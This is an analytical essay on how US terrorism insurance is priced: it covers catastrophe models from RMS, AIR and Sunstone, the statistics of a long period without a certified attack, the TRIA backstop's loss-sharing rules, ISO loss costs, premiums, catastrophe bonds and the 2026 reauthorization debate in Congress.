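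Other specialists were less confident. According to CFO, Hartwig, of the Insurance Information Institute, told Congress that accurate estimates of attack frequency were "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible in many circumstances". Guy Carpenter (2014), Major's firm when he published his model, said that probabilistic terrorism models involve considerable uncertainty because it is hard to predict how likely attacks are.

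RMS also answered the objection that governments might spend less on counterterrorism. It replied that governments adapt and find more money when the threat grows. This is plausible when the increase in the threat is large and visible. A fall in the share of plots stopped from 98% to 95% would be much harder to notice, because with ten plots a year it would mean about one more successful attack every three years. Yet it would multiply an insurer's expected loss by 2.5.

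### What attackers know

Engineers developed probabilistic risk analysis to study nuclear reactor accidents. They multiply the probabilities of successive steps, as AIR does for plots. Kardes and Hall considered the method useful for security, but wrote that it leaves out an adversary's decisions. The US National Research Council made the same criticism of a federal assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2008, saying that it treated intelligent adversaries as chance events.

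Holding attack probabilities fixed can overstate the benefit of a defense. In an invented example, analysts estimate a 60% chance that terrorists will use germ X, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 40% chance that they will use germ Y, which would kill 800. The expected toll of an attack is 920. A new vaccine then cuts the toll from germ X to 200. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected toll falls by 52%, to 440. But terrorists who have both germs and want to kill as many people as possible would have used X before the vaccine and would now use Y. For them, the toll falls by only 20%, from 1,000 to 800. The true benefit probably lies between these figures, because some terrorists could obtain only one of the germs. Bier made a similar point about smallpox, which potential attackers may be unable to get or may fear spreading to their own communities.

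Gerald Brown and Tony Cox objected to attack probabilities more generally in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that such probabilities reflect what the analyst knows, while attackers act on what they know. Suppose that each of two sites is equally likely to have good guards or bad ones. An attack succeeds 10% of the time against good guards and 70% of the time against bad ones. An analyst who can't tell which site has which guards would give an attack on either a 40% chance of success. Terrorists who watch both sites first can choose one with bad guards whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time, so their overall chance of success is 55%.

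Terrorists do gather such information. In July 2004, investigators in Pakistan found computer files containing detailed al-Qaeda surveillance of financial buildings in New York and Washington. The files recorded how security varied by place and time of day, and Woo cites them as proof of careful planning.

Woo replies that insurers need to estimate the average risk over many months and many buildings, not predict the next attack. A seismologist can likewise estimate the yearly chance of a given loss in California without knowing when the next large earthquake will strike. Police, by contrast, need to know which building is in danger this week. RMS added that, for the same reason, its analysts could work without classified information.

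This answers part of the objection. In the guard example, an analyst who knows that terrorists scout their targets can calculate the 55% without knowing which site has the bad guards. But the analyst still has to know how well terrorists scout and how often guards are bad, and can't learn either from a few attacks. The comparison with earthquakes is also imperfect because terrorists, unlike faults, can move to another city when defenses improve.

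The attackers in Woo's model choose their targets, so in principle the model avoids the National Research Council's criticism. In practice, his final formula works much like a table of probabilities, because it contains only the city's tier and the class of target. Two skyscrapers in the same city have the same likelihood of attack even if one is far better guarded, and the percentages stay fixed until someone revises the rankings or the constants.

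RMS also argued that its assumption that terrorists try to cause the greatest possible loss is cautious, because actual losses will be smaller than modeled ones if terrorists choose targets less effectively. This may be true of the national total, but not of every customer. Terrorists who choose badly, or who care about a local grievance, may attack places that the model treats as nearly safe. Insurers would then have charged too little in those places and too much in Manhattan.

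## How far the terrorism models can be checked

Florida's reviewers test a hurricane model partly by checking how well it reproduces the losses from known storms. Terrorism has caused few large insured losses against which to check a model. Mitchell and Silke reproduce a ranking of the ten costliest attacks up to the mid-2000s, in which September 11 accounts for 82% of all property and business interruption losses and cost about 21 times as much as the second-costliest attack.

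### Twenty-four years without a certified attack

Insurers can claim on the federal backstop only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, and the secretary may not certify one that causes less than $5 million in insured losses. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the government had never certified an attack or made a payment under TRIA, the 2002 law that created the backstop.

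If certifiable attacks occur independently at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of getting through 24 years without one is e^(−24*r*).

| True rate of certifiable attacks | Chance of none in 24 years |
|---|---|
| One in 5 years | 0.8% |
| One in 8 years | 5% |
| One in 20 years | 30% |
| One in 50 years | 62% |
| One in 100 years | 79% |
| One in 500 years | 95% |

Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. By that standard, 24 quiet years rule out only rates above about 12.5% a year, or one attack every eight years.

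Insurers need to distinguish between rates much lower than that. An attack that happens once in 50 years adds twice as much to the average annual loss as the same attack once in 100 years. The chance of a quiet period as long as the one since 2002 is 79% at the lower rate and 62% at the higher, so the quiet favors the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. An insurer that considered the two rates equally likely in 2002 should now give the lower one a 56% chance. It would take about 300 years without an attack to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1. If an attack happened next year, the record would favor the higher rate, but only by a factor of about 1.6.

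These calculations assume a constant rate, but modeling firms keep revising their rates. AIR lowered its rates in 2011 and raised them in 2016. Five years without an event are only 1.05 times as likely under a 1-in-100-year rate as under a 1-in-50-year rate, so a firm can replace its estimate long before anyone could show that it was wrong.

A quiet period can still be evidence against a model that simulates many attacks. AIR's catalog contains more than two attacks a year on average. If each were a separate event large enough to certify, 24 years without a certified attack would be almost impossible. Even if the attacks were grouped into plots of ten bombs each, the chance would be below 1%. Either most of AIR's simulated attacks cause too little insured damage to qualify, or the catalog contains too many attacks.

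The record for domestic attacks is also shorter, at 19 years, because the backstop covered only foreign terrorism until Congress amended the law in 2007. This raises the upper limit on their rate from one attack in eight years to about one in six. The record also leaves out attacks that the government did not certify, such as the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

A record that starts in 2002 leaves out September 11. From 1970 through 2026, a span of 57 years, the United States had one attack on that scale. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of once in about 2,250 years to once in ten years. The choice of 1970 is arbitrary, but no reasonable starting date would make the interval narrow.

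Ulrich, speaking for RMS, nevertheless told Congress in 2006 that the frequency of successful attacks was less uncertain than the frequency of hurricane landfalls. That may be true of the number of events in a given year, but an insurer's price depends on the proportional error in the estimated rate, and that error is far larger for rare attacks than for hurricanes.

### What the three models include

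The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association runs the same buildings through four hurricane models every year, so outsiders can see how much the models disagree. Nobody appears to have published a similar exercise for terrorism. Mitchell and Silke, who describe their 2023 article as the first overview of the three main terrorism models, compared the firms' technical documents. They called for running all three models on a standard portfolio as the next step. The table lists some of the differences they found.

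| | RMS | Touchstone (AIR) | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Countries and territories where the model estimates attack probabilities | 7 | United States only | 241 |
| Categories of target | 31 | 14 | 40 |
| Bomb sizes, in TNT equivalent | 272 to 10,000 kg | 226 to 23,000 kg | Under 25 to 10,000 kg |
| Shootings and truck rammings | No | No | Yes |

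RMS lists only places in important cities where an attack would do great damage and have a "high symbolic impact". Sunstone's list includes small council offices and rural railway stations, although it has gaps in sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia. Spreading one attack a year evenly over 300,000 targets instead of 7,000 would make each target's chance of attack 43 times smaller. The real models weight their targets, so they may agree much more closely about a famous tower. They could disagree completely about an ordinary building outside the major cities, because RMS's modeled loss is zero if neither the building nor anything near it is on its list.

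RMS and AIR left out bombs smaller than about 200 kilograms because they considered such bombs unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. That is reasonable for an insurer worried about insolvency, but it can distort the price of an individual policy. If a hotel would lose $2 million of income by closing after a shooting, and such a shooting happens there once in 2,000 years on average, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. Sunstone could include this loss, but the RMS and AIR models would leave it out even if the policy covered it.

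For the most destructive weapons, which firm models the larger attack depends on the type of attack. The largest release of the nerve agent sarin in RMS's model is 1,000 kilograms, ten times the largest in AIR's, but AIR's largest nuclear explosion is ten times RMS's. An insurer therefore can't correct for the differences by treating one firm as generally more pessimistic.

Mitchell and Silke conclude that two models can lead to "two entirely different insurance pricing prescriptions" for the same portfolio. They add that this uncertainty can raise prices, as Heitfield found for Florida homeowners. Both conclusions are plausible, but they are based on the models' designs rather than their output. Without results from both models for a common portfolio, nobody outside the firms can tell whether their prices would typically differ by 20% or by a factor of ten.

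Mitchell and Silke found that no model could reasonably claim to be the most credible in every respect. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, which promoted Sunstone as "consistently" more credible than its rivals, citing its global coverage and wide range of attacks (Guy Carpenter 2019). But a model can have both and still get the frequency of attacks wrong.

They also report that the models have changed little since their launch, apart from adjustments to inputs and calibration. Some of their evidence is old, as their account of RMS's method relies on a 2012 document and RMS released a newer version in October 2020. Still, they saw no great demand among insurers for a redesign, and suggested that this is because insurers understand the peril poorly and have suffered few large losses since 2001. If so, the lack of attacks that leaves the models untested has also reduced the pressure to improve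 them.

### How Congress's advisers and researchers used RMS's model

RMS's model had users outside the insurance industry. According to Ulrich, the Congressional Budget Office used it to measure how much risk the backstop transferred from insurers to the government, and to compare ways of dividing losses between them. He also listed the budget office's 2004 cost estimate for a bill to extend the backstop, a 2004 RAND study of government options, and a 2005 Wharton study as studies that used or cited RMS's analysis.

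Such uses show that serious analysts found the model helpful, but they do not test its accuracy. Ulrich mentions no comparison of the model's attack rates with outside evidence. RAND was also a partner of RMS as well as a user of its model, because RMS had helped it found a research center on terrorism risk.

Some model results depend less on the attack rates than others. For example, RMS calculated that insurers bore more than 80% of the expected yearly loss under the backstop as it then stood. Suppose the expected loss is $100 million a year, of which insurers pay $80 million and the government $20 million. If every attack rate is really twice as high, both amounts double and insurers still pay 80%.

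The rates might instead be too low only for the largest attacks, which account for $30 million of the expected loss, including all of the government's $20 million. Doubling those rates raises the total to $130 million and the government's part to $40 million, so the insurers' share falls to 69%. The expected cost to the government doubles in both cases. The model could therefore show fairly well how a proposal would divide losses even if it estimates the cost to taxpayers poorly.

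RMS used the 80% figure to argue that the backstop was not a subsidy and that Congress should renew it. Its clients, the insurers, had an interest in that conclusion.

RMS's customers can also test how sensitive their modelled losses are to the threat level by choosing an outlook of reduced, standard or increased risk, but they still have to decide which outlook to believe.

### The information that governments kept secret

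Ulrich told Congress that RMS had not used classified material or sought clearance to see it. Its analysts worked from academic research, expert opinion, court papers and a catalog of more than 24,000 terrorist events. He argued that much of the important information eventually became public, and that the delay mattered little because RMS updated its model once a year.

He nevertheless gave Congress a list of secret information that would help:

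- the number of plots in the past five years that the government had identified but not made public, how far each had advanced, and how confident officials were that it was real
- early signs that terrorists were changing their weapons or targets
- assessments of whether groups could carry out larger attacks than before, including known quantities of missing explosives
- the number of suspected sympathizers and where they were concentrated
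- the chance that an operative or a cargo would cross the border undetected
- security ratings for individual cities or targets.

Totals and summaries without names or sources would have been enough. Ulrich was wary of real-time warnings, because an insurer that learned of an imminent attack couldn't cancel its existing policies. If it bought reinsurance without sharing the warning, it would be taking advantage of the reinsurer. He also opposed putting classified data inside the models, since insurers would then need staff with security clearances to run them.

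The count of secret plots might have helped less than it seems. Suppose the public record for a decade contains 30 major plots, three of which the authorities failed to stop. The government then reveals another 30 that it stopped in secret. That doubles the number of known plots but cuts the share that went unstopped from 10% to 5%, so the estimate of unstopped plots stays at three a decade. The estimate also remains about as uncertain as before, with the top of its 95% confidence interval about 13 times the bottom. An insurer that updated the number of plots but kept the old 10% figure would wrongly double its estimate of unstopped plots.

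Details of the secret plots would be more useful for other parts of the model. Thirty more cases would double the evidence about which cities, targets and weapons terrorists prefer. Insurers could also spot a growing threat from a sudden rise in attempts, before any attack succeeded.

Insurers in the United States probably never received most of what Ulrich requested. Webel (2025), who has followed terrorism insurance for the Congressional Research Service since 2003, told Congress in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that the government may still hold much of the threat data closely for security reasons. Insurers could still have been briefed privately, but Webel added that tools for handling the risk had not developed as well as people had perhaps hoped when the law passed. In 2024, Treasury and the National Science Foundation invited proposals for research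 centers to improve the modeling of terrorism and catastrophic cyber risks. Two proposed centers were still in the planning phase in June 2026, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

Access to intelligence does not guarantee a good model. US government agencies could see secrets that insurers couldn't, yet *The frequency conundrum*, a Cranfield University paper on terrorism modeling for insurers, describes public reviews of the agencies' methods, including a 2010 review, as "pretty negative".

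### Which outputs have the best support

The models' estimates of damage from conventional bombs have the best support, because engineers can study explosions without a terrorist attack. Counter Terror Business' *Terrorism risk strategies* reports that Pool Re, the British government-backed pool, uses fluid dynamics to simulate how blast waves travel, and that experts at Cranfield calibrated its model. In CIR Magazine's *New models needed to address evolving terrorism risks*, George Wragg, a modeler at the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, claims only that such models are more accurate than the traditional assumption that an attack destroys everything within a given radius. Pool Re and Lockton Re both use these models in their business, so neither is an independent source, but Wragg's claim is easy to accept because buildings farther from a bomb generally suffer less damage.

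Good physics can't make up for missing data about the buildings. The Guy Carpenter commentary called vulnerability, meaning information about which structures, people and processes are most exposed to harm, the "most absent element" of insurers' terrorism modeling. Mitchell and Silke warn that simple rings and assumed street densities can make the estimated loss too high or too low. Estimates for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks are much weaker, and Ulrich called the severity of these attacks the largest source of volatility in the assessment.

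The models' ranking of places by risk has moderate support. In RMS's worldwide catalog, about 45% of jihadist attacks with car bombs or worse struck a country's political or economic capital, and two thirds struck one of its five main cities. Even if the 45% figure were based on only 200 attacks, its sampling error would be about seven percentage points. RMS's model of the United States assigned more than 75% of expected losses to five urban areas. This is broadly consistent with the catalog, because property in the largest cities also tends to be worth more, which makes their share of losses higher than their share of attacks.

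RMS used the catalog to build the model, so this check is not independent. The check also assumes that terrorists in the United States choose cities as jihadists do abroad, and domestic extremists may not. AIR's ranking gets similar support from its comparison with 32 terrorism cases. An insurer therefore has fair grounds for charging more in Manhattan than in Des Moines, but much weaker grounds for charging 20 times as much rather than five. Neither comparison helps the insurer rank two office towers on the same street.

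The models' yearly attack rates have the least support. Treasury avoids them in its annual survey by asking insurers only how much they would pay after a specified attack.

An insurer that wants to charge for the expected loss still has to assume an attack rate. If it assumes one attack in 50 years when the true rate is one in 100, it will overestimate every customer's expected loss by a factor of two. Even 48 years without an attack would be only 1.6 times as likely under the true rate as under the assumed one.

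## From modeled loss to the premium charged, 2002 to 2026

Many American insurers started from figures supplied by the Insurance Services Office (ISO) instead of choosing an attack rate themselves. ISO, the bureau that had drafted the terrorism exclusion after September 11, files advisory loss costs with state regulators. These are estimates of the expected loss per unit of cover, such as $100 of insured property, to which each insurer adds its own expenses and profit. After the federal backstop became law in November 2002, ISO used AIR's model to estimate loss costs for terrorism cover.

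### ISO's three tiers

AIR's modeled losses needed adjusting before insurers could use them to set prices. A 2005 Claims Journal report on a seminar for actuaries describes three adjustments by ISO. The first allowed for the gap between a building's value and the amount its owner insures it for. The second removed losses the federal government would pay, and the third added the cost of handling claims. ISO concentrated on commercial property but also covered general liability, commercial vehicles and package policies for small businesses.

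ISO sorted the country into three tiers. The top tier contained parts of Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Washington, with a loss cost of about $0.10 per $100 of property value, according to *Challenges for Terrorism Risk Insurance in the United States* (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2004). The middle tier contained Boston, Houston, Los Angeles, Philadelphia, Seattle and other parts of the top-tier cities. Everywhere else was in the lowest tier.

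At ISO's $0.10 per $100, the expected loss on a $50 million office building is $50,000 a year, as if an attack destroyed it once in 1,000 years. The cover offered to O'Hare and Midway airports in October 2001 cost $4.63 per $100, about 46 times as much, but that price included expenses and a risk load, came before the backstop, and was for liability rather than property damage. ISO's figure gave sellers a common starting point that they had lacked a year earlier.

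Lawrence Mirel, the chief insurance regulator of the District of Columbia, objected to Washington's place in the top tier. According to Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable*, he argued that terrorism models are inherently unreliable because they use too little data to quantify human behavior. Other regulators worried that high premiums would drive businesses out of the affected cities. ISO negotiated and eventually filed loss costs of at most about $0.03 per $100 for top-tier cities. The expected loss on the $50 million building fell from $50,000 to $15,000. According to Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, ISO no longer thought the figures adequately reflected the risk.

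Mirel's criticism is stronger against the model's attack rates than against its ranking of cities, which has more support. If regulators doubted the overall level, they could have asked ISO to cut every tier by the same proportion. The negotiation instead cut the top tier, which removed much of the price difference between cities.

ISO reviewed its loss costs in 2004, began filing new ones late that year, and had approval in 45 jurisdictions by April 2005. Most filings were for increases, because many cities and counties had moved from the lowest tier to the middle one. Claims Journal attributes the larger changes around big cities mainly to the wide reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The model's damage estimates for these attacks are its least reliable, and they caused much of the change in price.

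### Dividing one loss under the current rules

The backstop affects premiums because it determines which part of a modeled loss an insurer has to pay. Insurers pay the government nothing for it in advance. TRIA requires them to offer terrorism cover on terms that don't differ materially from the rest of the policy, but they can set the price, subject to state rating laws. Customers can decline the cover unless state law requires it, as it usually does for workers' compensation.

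After an attack, the Federal Insurance Office describes the following steps:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism.
2. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in total that year. This threshold is the program trigger.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of commercial insurance that the program covers.
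4. Above its deductible, the insurer pays 20% of its losses and the government pays 80%.
5. Once the year's losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay any more.

Suppose an attack costs three insurers $10 billion.

| Insurer | Eligible premiums last year | Loss | Deductible | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
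| B | $20 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $4.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| C | $10 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Total | $35 billion | $10 billion | | $6.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

Insurer A pays its $1 billion deductible and 20% of the remaining $3 billion. Insurer B has a larger loss but gets a third as much from the government, because it sells more insurance and so has a larger deductible. Insurer C's loss is below its deductible, so it gets nothing.

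The government then recovers its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance customers, including those who declined terrorism cover. The amount it must recover depends on the industry retention, which is the smaller of the year's total insured loss and the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. The Congressional Research Service puts eligible premiums at $314.1 billion in 2024, which implies combined deductibles of about $63 billion. The $10 billion loss in this example is smaller, so it is the retention. Insurers have paid $6.8 billion of it, and the government must recover the other $3.2 billion.

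The law sets the surcharge at 140% of that amount, or $4.48 billion. For an attack in 2026, the government would have to collect it by the end of September 2029. Spread over three years, it would add about half a percent to commercial premiums.

For the largest losses, part of the recovery is optional. If an attack cost $90 billion and insurers paid $50 billion of it, the government would pay the other $40 billion. With a retention of $60 billion, it would have to recover $10 billion, the difference between the retention and what insurers paid, plus the extra 40%. It could choose whether to recover the remaining $30 billion.

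The rules leave two gaps. A small insurer with $50 million of eligible premiums has a deductible of $10 million. But if it alone suffers a $150 million loss, the industry total is below the trigger and it must pay everything, three times its yearly eligible premiums. At the other extreme, workers' compensation losses alone reach $160 billion in the Wharton study's New York nuclear scenario. That is $60 billion above the cap, and the law leaves Congress to decide who would pay the excess.

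### What the backstop takes out of the price

The three-event catalog from the first section can show how these rules change a premium. It contained a $50 million loss with a yearly rate of 0.02, a $200 million loss with a rate of 0.01, and a $1 billion loss, event C, with a rate of 0.002. Suppose the events are now terrorist attacks, and other insurers lose enough in the two larger ones to meet the trigger. As before, the risk load is 20% of the standard deviation and expenses are 27% of the premium.

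| | No backstop | Insurer with $2 billion of eligible premiums | Insurer with $500 million of eligible premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible | None | $400 million | $100 million |
| Insurer's payment in event C | $1 billion | $520 million | $280 million |
| Average annual loss | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.8 million |
| Standard deviation | $49.5 million | $31.5 million | $18.7 million |
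| Premium for the whole portfolio | $20.4 million | $14.2 million | $8.9 million |
| Premium if event C is twice as likely | $27.9 million | $17.7 million | $10.7 million |

For the smaller insurer, the backstop cuts the premium by more than half. It also makes the premium less sensitive to the rate of event C, the least certain number in the catalog. Doubling that rate raises the premium by 37% without a backstop but by only 20% with one. An insurer can therefore tolerate a poor estimate of how often the rarest attacks occur, because the government bears most of the cost of errors.

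The larger insurer in the table bears 81% of its expected loss, close to the more than 80% that RMS calculated for insurers as a whole. Yet its premium falls by 31%, because the backstop reduces its risk load as well as its expected loss. RMS's figure could be correct and still understate the backstop's value, because it measures only the average loss, not the volatility that insurers hold capital against.

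Insurers' share of the expected loss has probably grown since RMS made that calculation, assuming the mix of likely attacks has stayed the same. Between 2015 and 2020, according to Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, the government's share above the deductible fell from 85% to 80%, and the trigger rose from $100 million to $200 million. An insurer's deductible also rises when it sells more insurance.

Changes in the law alone can greatly affect the premium. In 2003, the deductible was 7% of premiums, and the government paid 90% of losses above it. On those terms, the smaller insurer's average annual loss would have been $1.5 million and its premium $4.6 million. Under today's rules, the premium for the same terrorism risk is $8.9 million, almost twice as much. Few revisions of the models' attack rates could have changed the premium more.

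The size of the deductible also complicates ISO's work. A $50 million building adds different amounts to the net losses of the two insurers in the table, because the government starts paying at a lower level of loss for the smaller one. ISO publishes its loss costs for many insurers to use, so its allowance for the backstop can't be exactly right for all of them.

### What customers paid

The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025, or between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the eligible types of insurance. This estimate excludes captives, which are insurers that companies own to cover their own risks. The Congressional Research Service gives a figure of $68.3 billion, also from Treasury, which may be higher because it includes captives.

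The Congressional Research Service reports that insurers add no specific charge for 30% to 35% of the terrorism cover they provide, and that nearly 80% of customers have cover by the highest measure. If both shares refer to premiums, policies with a separate terrorism charge account for a little over half of eligible premiums, and that charge would average roughly 2% to 4% of the policy's price. This estimate is rough because it combines recent shares with an average over 23 years.

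An insurer that makes no specific charge for terrorism may still have included it in the price of the whole policy. But an insurer that thought terrorism was a significant cost would have a reason to show the charge separately, if only so that customers could decline the cover and pay less. Providing the cover without a specific charge resembles the silent cover of the 1990s, except that insurers now know they have agreed to cover terrorism.

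Brokers' figures for take-up, the share of customers who buy the cover, are lower. The broker Marsh surveys 1,500 to 1,600 of its clients, mostly medium and large companies, and in the decade to 2015 about 60% of them had cover under TRIA. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther warn against treating the rest as uninsured, because some companies buy separate terrorism policies that don't depend on the federal program and others use captives.

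In 2015, 72% of Marsh's clients in the Northeast bought terrorism cover, more than in any other region. Modeled risk is far higher in New York than in other cities, so the regional difference seems consistent with customers responding to risk, though lenders' requirements may explain much of it. In letters printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the National Association of Realtors calls terrorism insurance a prerequisite for financing across much of the commercial property market. An owner with a large mortgage in Manhattan may buy cover because the bank requires it, regardless of how the owner judges the threat.

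The Federal Insurance Office found that places of worship buy terrorism cover more often than businesses do and spend a larger share of their premiums on it. Yet RMS's list of targets favors places where an attack would do great damage, and few churches or synagogues fit that description. The share may be larger because insurers are responding to recent shootings, or because a minimum charge takes up more of a small premium.

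Treasury also reports that take-up has recently declined somewhat, while the price has remained a low and consistent percentage of premiums. It suggests that general insurance market conditions could explain the decline, but it can't rule out other customer decisions from the data.

### Whether $64 billion was too much

Insurers have collected $64 billion in terrorism premiums and have never had to pay for a certified attack. Some of that was profit, but even correctly priced insurance against rare disasters looks too expensive in years without one.

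The total is about $2.8 billion a year. In the smaller insurer's example above, expected losses were 31% of the premium, and the rest covered expenses and risk load. The same share of the industry total would be about $860 million a year for losses. September 11 cost about $60 billion in current dollars. If insurers had to bear such a loss in full and had no other losses, $860 million a year would pay for one every 70 years. At that rate, the chance of 23 years without one is 72%.

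The premiums are therefore consistent with a rate that the quiet years don't rule out. A rate half as high is also possible, and would mean that insurers charged about twice the expected cost. Treating every policy alike also hides differences between them, since the same charge could be too high for a warehouse in Nebraska and too low for a tower in Manhattan.

### How much the models explain

The models had some influence. AIR's output determined the tier ISO assigned to each city, and the 2004 review moved many places up a tier. Insurers also used the models to limit their accumulations. A model can also reduce the extra amount insurers charge because they don't know the odds.

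Experiments suggest how large that amount is. In a survey that Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther describe, underwriters asked for 1.43 to 1.77 times as much to insure a factory against an earthquake when the probability and the loss were ambiguous as when both were precise. In a later experiment on flood and hurricane damage, ambiguity or disagreement among experts raised prices by about 30%. Insurers seemed to charge more when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range. Two terrorism models that give very different estimates might therefore lower premiums less than one model that gives a wide range.

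These effects are real but small compared with the price increases after September 11. The price at Chicago's airports rose 278-fold, and the kind of ambiguity tested in the experiments could explain less than a doubling. Most of the increase must have come from lost capital, the withdrawal of reinsurance and a change in what insurers thought possible. Prices fell after TRIA replaced part of that reinsurance at no initial charge. ISO published its loss costs at about the same time, so it is impossible to separate the two causes completely by timing. However, the backstop removed billions of dollars of potential losses from insurers, while the loss costs only described the losses that remained.

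Later prices also tracked the models poorly. AIR lowered its attack rates in 2011 and raised them in 2016, and successive renewals of the federal program made insurers responsible for more of each loss. Premiums should have moved noticeably if they had followed modeled losses, but Treasury found that terrorism coverage made up a consistent percentage of premiums in the years it studied. Treasury's data give little sign that new attack rates led to new prices, though they cover only part of the period and averages can hide opposite changes for different customers.

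Competition is a likely reason why terrorism premiums don't always rise with modeled losses. Suppose a company pays $500,000 for property insurance and another $15,000 for terrorism cover. If its insurer's new model doubles the expected terrorism loss, the insurer could raise the terrorism charge to $30,000. But a rival that wants the $500,000 policy can keep the terrorism charge at $15,000 or drop it altogether. That year's losses are unlikely to show which insurer was right.

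Insurers tend to express the charge as a percentage of the property premium, which further weakens its link to terrorism risk. In an invented example, two buildings are worth $50 million each, one on the coast near Miami and one in central Chicago. The Miami owner pays $400,000 for property insurance because of hurricanes, while the Chicago owner pays $100,000. If an insurer charges each of them 3% of that premium for terrorism cover, the Miami owner pays $12,000 and the Chicago owner $3,000. RMS attributed 15% of the country's expected terrorism loss to Chicago, and Miami was not among its top five urban areas. A flat percentage would charge the Miami owner more because of hurricanes, even if terrorists were much more likely to attack the Chicago building.

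Regulation limits how much premiums can differ between customers, as well as their overall level. The dispute over ISO's top tier showed that state officials could get a modeled estimate cut by about 70%. Workers' compensation insurers have even less freedom because they also can't cap what they pay.

### Capital, rating agencies and bonds

Capital can affect the premium for a single building more than any estimate of attack frequency does. If a rating agency such as A.M. Best is concerned about an insurer's concentrated exposure, the insurer may lose its rating and then lose customers.

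Building D, the $90 million building in the earlier example, added $36 million to an insurer's loss from a benchmark truck bomb. At ISO's negotiated top-tier loss cost, its expected loss would be $27,000 a year. If the insurer had to raise another $36 million of capital to keep its rating, and investors wanted 8% a year above what that money earned in safe bonds, the capital would cost $2.9 million a year, about a hundred times the expected loss and more than any owner would pay. In practice, the same capital also backs the insurer's fire and hurricane policies, so terrorism premiums have to cover only part of its cost. But once terrorism becomes the insurer's largest possible loss, insuring another building on that street may be unprofitable at any realistic price. The insurer then sells less cover there, even though the attack rates in its model haven't changed.

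Catastrophe bonds are another source of capital. Investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and in return the bonds pay higher interest than ordinary ones. Because these investors can usually spread their money across many risks, they might accept a lower risk load than an insurer would.

Very few catastrophe bonds have covered terrorism, while those for natural disasters amount to tens of billions of dollars. In 2003 Golden Goal Finance issued about $260 million of bonds to protect FIFA, world football's governing body, if the 2006 World Cup had to be canceled for any of several reasons, including terrorism. Britain's Pool Re sponsored the first catastrophe bond devoted to terrorism in 2019, for £75 million, and another for £100 million in 2022.

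Such bonds are rare partly because their investors depend on a modeled probability more than an insurer does, since they cannot inspect the buildings, turn away a customer or renegotiate the price a year later. A large attack might also cause the rest of their investments to fall, which a hurricane seldom does. Insurers in the United States have another reason not to issue the bonds, because the government covers most of their losses above a deductible without charging them in advance. The small number of bonds is therefore only weak evidence about whether investors trust the models.

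### The renewal in Congress

Congress created the backstop for three years and has renewed it four times. It lapsed once, at the end of 2014, and Congress restored it in January 2015. The current program expires on December 31, 2027.

The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend the program through 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The bill, printed in the Congressional Record, would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million for attacks in 2029 or later. Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and normally decide within another 90, though it could extend the review until a year after the damage occurred.

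These changes would make little difference to modeled losses. The bill does not change the deductible, the government's share, the $200 million trigger or the $100 billion cap, and an attack that costs less than $10 million is far below the trigger. According to an estimate that accompanied the bill, it would reduce the federal deficit by more than $1 billion, probably because the surcharge recovers more than the government pays out.

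A more ambitious proposal failed in committee by 49 votes to 2. It would have raised the trigger to $250 million, reduced the government's share to 70% and required a study of charging insurers a yearly fee (Hermann 2026, *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*). In the three-event example, a 70% share would raise the smaller insurer's premium by about 15%. A fee would be a bigger change in principle, since the government would then have to set its own price for the tail of the loss distribution.

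The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). In July, the Senate version had been a plain seven-year extension without the House's changes (Miller, 2026, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*). The two chambers still differed over thresholds when the Senate voted (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

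Neither bill had become law by December 7, 2026. The House had scheduled a vote on the Senate bill for the next day, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). If the House passes that bill unchanged, it can go straight to the president. Insurers have a reason to want an answer before the new year, because a one-year policy starting in February 2027 will still be in force when the current program ends.

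## Whether terrorism premiums rewarded protection

The price of terrorism cover in the United States depended largely on which of ISO's three tiers a building stood in, and often on what its owner paid for fire and storm cover, neither of which changes when the owner hires guards. To reward security measures, an insurer has to estimate how much they lower the expected loss and check that the customer has them. Doing both must cost less than it saves.

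### What a discount requires

Suppose an office tower has an expected terrorism loss of $10,000 a year, $4,000 from attacks on the tower and $6,000 from attacks on its neighbors. Guards and barriers halve the chance that an attack on the tower succeeds, which saves the insurer $2,000 a year. If an inspection costs $4,500 and stays valid for three years, it costs the insurer $1,500 a year, leaving $500 a year for a discount. At a building with a tenth of the expected loss, the same measures would save only $200 a year, far less than the $1,500 annual cost of the inspection.

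The models could help with only part of the estimate. An owner could get credit for a concrete frame, because RMS and Touchstone account for construction when they estimate damage. Verisk's product page *Terrorism models* lists 45 construction classes and 110 occupancy classes. But as far as the published descriptions show, the owner would get no credit for guards, even though hiring them is much quicker and easier than changing a building's frame.

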